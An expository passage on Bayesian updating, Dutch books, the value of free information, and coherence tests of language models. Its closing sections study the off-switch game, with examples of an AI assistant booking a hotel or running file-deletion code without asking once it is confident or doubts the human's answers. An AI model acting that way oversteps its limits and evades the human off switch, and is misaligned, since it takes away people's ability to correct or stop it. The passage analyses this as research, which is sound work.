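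Skyrms replied that this assumes the bettor leaves too early. In Lewis's example, suppose the agent sees the trap and refuses to trade today. If e turns out true, the bettor can still offer her $0.60 for a $1 ticket on A, and by then she'll think the price fair. Today she values that ticket, given e, at $0.80. Refusing therefore has an expected value of −0.20 × 0.5, or −$0.10, the same as walking into the trap. If the bettor adds a tiny premium to each trade, walking in is better, since it involves four trades instead of one. The bettor would also have reason to make the later offer, because if he started with her credences and updated by conditioning, he would expect to gain 20 cents from it.

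The reply works for Lewis's case, but the drinker's case shows its limits. If she refuses the first bet and the bettor waits for her in the bar, she has an even chance of taking the second bet while drunk. As she sees it now, that bet would certainly lose 3 units. Refusing is therefore worth −1.5, and she does better to accept the sure loss of 1. Yet nobody would tell her to change her present opinion about drunk driving. The threat of a loss shows that her present and later credences conflict, but not which of them is at fault. The calculation also assumes that she can't bind herself today to refuse tomorrow's offer, though people can sometimes do this, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

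Skyrms agreed with both critics that the proof doesn't show that anyone must have an updating rule, and that an agent shouldn't do just anything to be coherent. Ulysses, for example, could have restored his coherence by becoming certain in advance that the voyage would be safe, but the argument didn't require him to. The remaining result covers only one setting. If an agent commits to a rule for updating when she learns which of several propositions is true, conditioning is the only rule that is safe from such bets, even when she knows what the bettor is planning.

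### What the agent expects in the long run

If condition M holds from each day to the next, an agent's credences in q over a long series of days form a martingale. Her credences may move a lot, but whatever has happened so far, her expected next credence equals her present one. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 provably converges to a limit with probability 1, so her credences do too. Skyrms summed this up as "Coherence entails convergence." The standard proof makes the idealising assumption that infinitely many bets are allowed, but a version of the result holds with finitely many at a time.

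The probability in this theorem is the agent's own, so although she is certain that her credence will settle down, she may be wrong. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) describes an agent who is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3 and thinks these equally likely. The coin is actually fair. The numbers of heads and tails will keep becoming equal, and each time they do, her credences return to 1/2. The next toss raises one of them to 2/3. This goes on forever, even though she conditions correctly on every toss. She gave no credence to the coin being fair, so she was certain this wouldn't happen.

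Even a credence that does settle may settle in the wrong place. One that stays at 0.5 forever is a martingale too.

### Agents that learn by thinking

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, adopts radical probabilism for a different reason than Jeffrey did. An agent can change its mind by thinking for longer, without observing anything. It might run a quick test, find that a large number is very probably prime, and later prove that it isn't. Conditioning doesn't naturally account for this change, since the agent had all the relevant facts from the start.

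Lewis's argument seems to rule out such changes, but Demski objects that it relies on the bettor knowing how the agent will update. A Dutch book is supposed to work for a bettor who knows no more than the agent does. If he can foresee her new credences and she can't, her losses show only that he was better informed. The argument therefore establishes only that an agent who knows how she will update should do so by conditioning, or by kinematics if the evidence is uncertain. In Skyrms's version the rule is public, so the agent knows it too and the objection doesn't refute the proof. The objection does limit which agents the proof applies to, much as Skyrms's own concession about updating rules did.

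Demski argues that although an AI system is a program whose updates follow a rule, the agent may be able to find out what a long computation will produce only by running it. The rule can't help the agent set today's prices if she can't consult it in time.

Such an agent's credence today must still equal the expected value of her credence tomorrow, because the betting argument for this requires only her present expectation, not knowledge of the rule. Condition M is harder to apply. Demski says a radical probabilist would trust the result of more thinking but refuse a psychedelic pill that rearranged her beliefs. This is Ulysses's problem again, and the betting arguments don't determine which processes she should trust.

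*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, makes these ideas precise for mathematical reasoning. Their algorithm gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1 and revises the prices each day. The bettors are traders, which are betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. Limiting their computing power deals with the problem of the well-informed bettor. The algorithm must prevent any trader from making unbounded profits while risking only a bounded amount. This requirement also drops the demand for a guaranteed win on each set of bets.

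Demski explains how this forces prices to settle. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time, without limit. The algorithm has to prevent that, so its prices must converge. This is stronger than the martingale result, which shows only that an agent expects its beliefs to converge. But the guarantee concerns the long run, and a user can't infer from it how good the prices are on any given day. Logical induction also replaces condition M with a slightly weaker requirement, because the full condition causes problems in certain cases.

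### Testing language models

One-time coherence is fairly easy to test in a language model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and computed the profit a bettor could guarantee. In one set of answers, two non-overlapping ranges had probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but their combined range had 0.8167 instead of the sum, 0.7833. Average guaranteed profits ran from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to about 20 cents for the least coherent.

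Testing coherence over time requires a series of credences. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) collected these from six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured a given answer at each step, from 0 to 1. The researchers then measured whether the starting belief predicted the later change. For a martingale, the slope of that relationship should be 0.

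When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The slope averaged 0.037 on the forecasting questions and 0.103 on the forum questions. At a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains on average 0.05 more per step than one that starts at 0.4. On the forecasting questions, slopes further from 0 went with less accurate answers.

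A positive slope isn't quite proof of incoherence, because Condition M concerns what an agent expects of its own future credences, while the score measures how those credences actually changed. Suppose a cautious agent gives credence 0.7 to claims that are true nine times in ten, and 0.3 to claims that are true one time in ten. When it learns the truth by conditioning, its credences will on average move away from 0.5, and the slope will be positive. The score therefore tests coherence and calibration together.

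Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite pattern. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments over ten rounds and received real results from published chemistry and protein datasets. Again a second model estimated their beliefs, this time about which ingredients belonged to the best candidate. The slopes were negative at every step, so the models were over-reacting to new results. Beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones.

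The two studies used different models and gave them different information. The models in He and colleagues' earlier study mostly reconsidered information they already had, while those in Akke and colleagues' study received new data each round. Measurement error can also affect the slopes. If the second model's reading of a belief is too high at one step, its next reading will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian agent with this kind of noise in the readings and got a slope of −0.035. Their corrected method gave 0.002, indistinguishable from 0, and the language models' slopes were still negative with it. The same kind of noise would have lowered the slopes in He and colleagues' study, so it can't explain why they were positive.

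## When free knowledge is worth having, from 1990 to the present

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms stated the assumptions Good had left implicit and gave examples of what goes wrong without them.

First, gathering the information must not change the world or the agent's options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. When Abbott asks whether he's sure it's dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was free and informative, but it used up the match.

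The agent must also be certain that she will condition on what she sees and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagined a prisoner who is sure that the villain Khan is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her condition on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagined a compulsive loser who conditions perfectly and then picks the worst act available. If they know how they will respond to the result, neither should want to see it before choosing. The prisoner has this reason to refuse even if she is wrong about the worm, because the calculation uses her own expectations.

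### From conditioning to condition M

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem beyond conditioning to agents who use Jeffrey's rule to learn from uncertain evidence.

In the earlier jellybean example, the agent can't describe in advance exactly what she will see in the dim light, but she can list the credences in red that she might end up with, say 0.7 and 0.3. She can then treat "my credence in red will be 0.7" as if it were the result of an experiment. If she satisfies condition M and expects to update by kinematics, her credence in cinnamon given that statement is already 0.59, the credence she would have after looking. Good's proof then works with such statements in place of the results e.

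Skyrms saw that the result depends mostly on condition M. As in Ramsey's argument, the expected utility of an agent's best act forms a convex curve when plotted against her credence, because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each act. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point. By condition M, the average of her possible later credences is her present credence. So, on average, her best act after learning has at least as high an expected utility as her best act now. The same argument works with many propositions at once.

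The change of belief might come from a glance, a conversation or an hour's thought, as long as condition M holds.

It isn't enough for the later credences to have the right average. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in Q and expects some process to leave her with a credence of either 2/3 or 1/3, with equal chances. The average is 1/2, as it should be. But she thinks the process is misleading, so that

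Pr(Q, given that I shall believe Q to degree 2/3) = 1/3.

She can take or decline a bet that wins $1 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. Deciding now is worth nothing to her. If she goes through the process and ends up at 2/3, she will take the bet, which has an expected loss of 1/3 of a dollar by her current probabilities. If she ends up at 1/3, she will decline. The process therefore has an expected value of 1/2 × (−1/3), a loss of about 17 cents, so she should refuse it.

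Jensen's inequality still holds here, but it applies to the value of her later choice as calculated from her later credences. At a credence of 2/3 she will expect to gain 1/3 of a dollar, so the process looks worth 17 cents. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Skyrms and some later writers define the value of learning this way. Pettigrew prefers to use the agent's present credences, which seems right, since she must decide now whether to learn. The two calculations agree when condition M holds.

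The example generalises to any case in which her current credence in Q, given that her later credence will be a, differs from a. At some price between those two values, she would later make a bet on which she now expects to lose money. If the bet is void unless her later credence is a, she should refuse to learn before deciding whether to make it. So the theorem can hold for every decision only if condition M holds.

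### When thinking isn't free

Skyrms warned against concluding, because the theorem covers learning by thinking, that an agent should always think for longer when thinking is free. Suppose that more free information is always available and that the agent can always put off her choice. If she accepts every offer of information, she never acts. Each step looks worthwhile by itself, but the theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, so it does not support a policy of never choosing.

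He gave a less artificial case in which a demon who is good at predicting choices puts money in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take. It puts $1,000 in box A or $1,100 in box B. As the agent leans towards B, she becomes more confident that the money is in A, and as she leans towards A, she becomes more confident that it is in B. Deliberating is risky if she might never settle, because she would then get nothing, so it may be better to pick a box at once.

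### Peeking into Newcomb's box

Good worked within Savage's decision theory, in which the agent's choice doesn't affect her credences about the state of the world. Jeffrey developed what is now called evidential decision theory, which weights each outcome of an act by the agent's credence in that outcome given that she performs the act. Skyrms used a version of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails on Jeffrey's theory.

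The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. An experimenter has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Skyrms supposed that the agent thinks the prediction more than 0.6 likely to be right, whichever choice she makes. With a figure of 0.7, the evidential calculation gives:

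- taking one box: 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000
- taking both: 0.3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $301,000

So she takes one box. The experimenter then offers her a free look inside it before she chooses, adding that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. If she sees the million, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees that the box is empty, taking both gives her $1,000 instead of nothing. She knows that she will take both boxes either way, so she expects $301,000 if she looks. She should refuse, and would even pay up to $399,000 to avoid looking.

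Some defenders of evidential decision theory hoped to avoid one-boxing. They suggested that an agent about to take one box should first update on that fact, which would make taking both look better. Skyrms replied that this update is itself free information, and that an agent who turns down the peek may have the same reason to turn down the update.

Causal decision theory ignores any evidence that an act provides about things it can't affect. Whatever credence the agent has that the million is there, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. She takes both whether or not she looks, so looking does no harm. Skyrms argued that the theorem holds for causal decision theory in general, including versions in which an act and a state fix only the chances of the outcomes. He required that learning the result not change how much the agent values the outcomes, and that it tell her only about the state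 of the world, not about what each act would lead to in a given state.

Maher challenged this in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990). A symptomatic act is evidence for a state that it doesn't tend to cause. If such an act would influence the agent's later choices, causal decision theory can make it rational for her to refuse a free observation.

For example, suppose a gene makes people inquisitive, and a woman has credence 1/2 that she carries it. Before deciding whether to take a bet that wins $1 if she has the gene and loses $2 if she doesn't, she can read a free leaflet on an unrelated subject. Choosing to read it would raise her credence in the gene to 0.9, and she would then take the bet. But reading can't give her the gene, so the causal calculation uses her present credence of 1/2, at which the bet has an expected loss of 50 cents, and she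 does better not to read the leaflet. If she could commit now to declining the bet, reading it would do no harm. Maher's paper contains the general result that causal decision theory never advises against free observation if the agent can control her future choices.

Pettigrew reports a more recent theorem by Michael Nielsen about theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. On such a theory, free information is never harmful, whatever the decision, if and only if the agent learns by conditioning and supposes by "imaging". Imaging moves the probability of each possible world to worlds in which she performs the act, in proportions that don't depend on how probable the worlds are. Some forms of causal decision theory use imaging, but evidential decision theory doesn't. The theorem doesn't treat looking as an act that might itself be a symptom, so Maher's problem remains.

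### Risk and ambiguity

The theorem fails in other theories because they reject expected utility. Some people care more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected utility allows. Ahmed and Salow use an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. The table gives the prizes in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
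| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory allows both preferences by letting an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes.

Suppose the agent can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, both choices become the same choice, between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. An agent who would then take the chance in effect gets C, though she now prefers D. One who would take the certain million in effect gets B, though she now prefers A. So she should refuse the information before at least one of the two choices.

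Imprecise credences can have a similar effect. Pettigrew discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent might treat every chance of black from 0 to 2/3 as possible, and choose the act whose lowest possible expected value is highest. She will prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, to one on "red or yellow", whose chance might be only 1/3. But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she will switch to "red or yellow", because it still has at least a 1/3 chance while "black or yellow" might have none. If she learns that the ball is yellow, both bets win. Looking first therefore gives her the same winnings as "red or yellow", the bet she now likes less.

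Defenders of expected utility use these cases against rival theories. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who knew of only one kind of theory under which people never pay to avoid free data: Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that meets certain technical conditions. Others have called aversion to free information absurd, or taken it to show that departures from expected utility are irrational.

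Ahmed and Salow doubt that this is a neutral test. Evidence that doesn't settle a question can mislead. Expected utility theory implies that the likely benefits outweigh that risk, but someone who gives more weight to bad outcomes could reasonably disagree. Insisting that she must want the evidence comes close to assuming that expected utility theory is right.

### Evidence that forms no partition

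Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample keeps expected utility but changes the evidence. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance only narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers, centred on the true one. If the hand is at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. If it is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. These possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition.

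She can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is odd, or a similar ticket for even. Before looking, she has credence 1/2 in each and should buy neither. If she looks and the hand is at 52, two of the three numbers left are odd, so she will have credence 2/3 in odd and buy the losing ticket. The same happens wherever the hand is, so looking is certain to cost her 60 cents.

An obvious objection is that if she knew her evidence was "51, 52 or 53", she could work out that the hand must be at 52. Ahmed and Salow reply that with inexact perception, people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is. They also consider the case where a glance would make her most confident in the middle number. The problem disappears if that confidence is high enough, but with suitable ticket prices it remains if she gives each neighbouring number a credence above 1/4.

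The clock case also violates condition M. Before she looks, her credence in odd, given that she will believe it to degree 2/3, is 0. Skyrms's version of the theorem therefore excludes the case. Ahmed and Salow think this makes the theorem's idea of learning too narrow, since looking at a clock seems an ordinary way to learn something.

They propose that an agent should make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free, a principle that holds in both of their counterexamples. A computer that could detect the hand's exact position could buy the right ticket for the agent without telling her anything. She could not get the same result by looking for herself.

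### Agents who doubt their own updating

Even with ordinary evidence and expected utility, an agent may doubt that she will condition. In one of Neth's examples, Ann doesn't know which way a coin is biased and can see one toss before betting on the next. Her credence that the second toss will match the first is 2/3. She can decline to bet, take a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or take a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. After seeing a head, she should take the moderate bet on heads, with an expected gain of 1/3 of a dollar. But she fears that she might overreact, become more than 0.9 sure of another head and take the reckless bet. By her present lights, that bet would lose $2 on average. If ε is the probability of overreacting, seeing the toss is worth

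(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative when ε is above 1/7.

Neth proved that if an agent has any positive probability of failing to condition on what she learns, there is some decision for which she should refuse free information. This holds even if she never actually fails. The proof assumes that her failures don't track the truth, which rules out cases where a lucky hunch would make her more accurate. Neth uses the result to explain why people grade essays without seeing names or avoid checking their investments every day. They may suspect that they will give the information too much weight.

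This weakens the argument against risk-weighted utility, because expected utility theory can also require people to avoid free information. But I think the cases still differ, because Ann avoids the coin toss only when she expects to misuse it, while the agent in Allais's example can refuse free information even if she fully trusts herself to update correctly.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also applies this reasoning to whether an AI system would let people turn it off. It models a robot that acts to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

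In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 0.6 chance that Alice likes the idea, in which case her average utility is 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

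Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might either help or harm. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. A switch that went off at random would give the robot no such reason to wait. If Rob had a 0.4 chance of losing power whatever Alice wanted, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6.

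The result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their model, a robot has less reason to wait for the human when it is more certain of what the human wants and when the human is more prone to error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

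One of Neth's two criticisms starts from Skyrms's point that the agent must be certain that it will condition and then choose the best act. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so a real AI system could at best approximate it. A system that knew it was only approximating would have some doubt about its own updating, and might then have reason to avoid learning what people want.

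The other criticism applies even to a perfect Bayesian. Suppose Rob now thinks that Alice's utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more. But suppose there is a probability ε that Alice's answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

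Once ε is above about 1.2%, this falls below 40 and Rob books without asking. A lower error rate wouldn't guarantee that Rob asks first, since Rob could be even more confident that the booking is right.

Good's theorem still holds in this case. It assumes that the agent has the same options after learning as before, and deferring to Alice takes away Rob's option of booking after she says no. If 2% of answers are misleading and Alice seems to say no, booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8, so Rob would prefer to go ahead. Listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, while deferring is worth only 39.68.

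One reply is that a robot shouldn't always defer to people whose answers are unreliable, as the toddler example shows. Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given Rob's beliefs, and that it may look sensible to us if those beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A mistake could also do far more harm than a bad hotel booking. In another of Russell's examples, a robot confident in its plan to stop climate change turns the sky orange permanently.

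Private information can also make deference suboptimal when the human is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with file-deletion code, where only the assistant knows which operating system the code suits. The assistant's expected payoff is 1 if it always asks before running the code, but it can get 1.75 by sometimes running it without asking.
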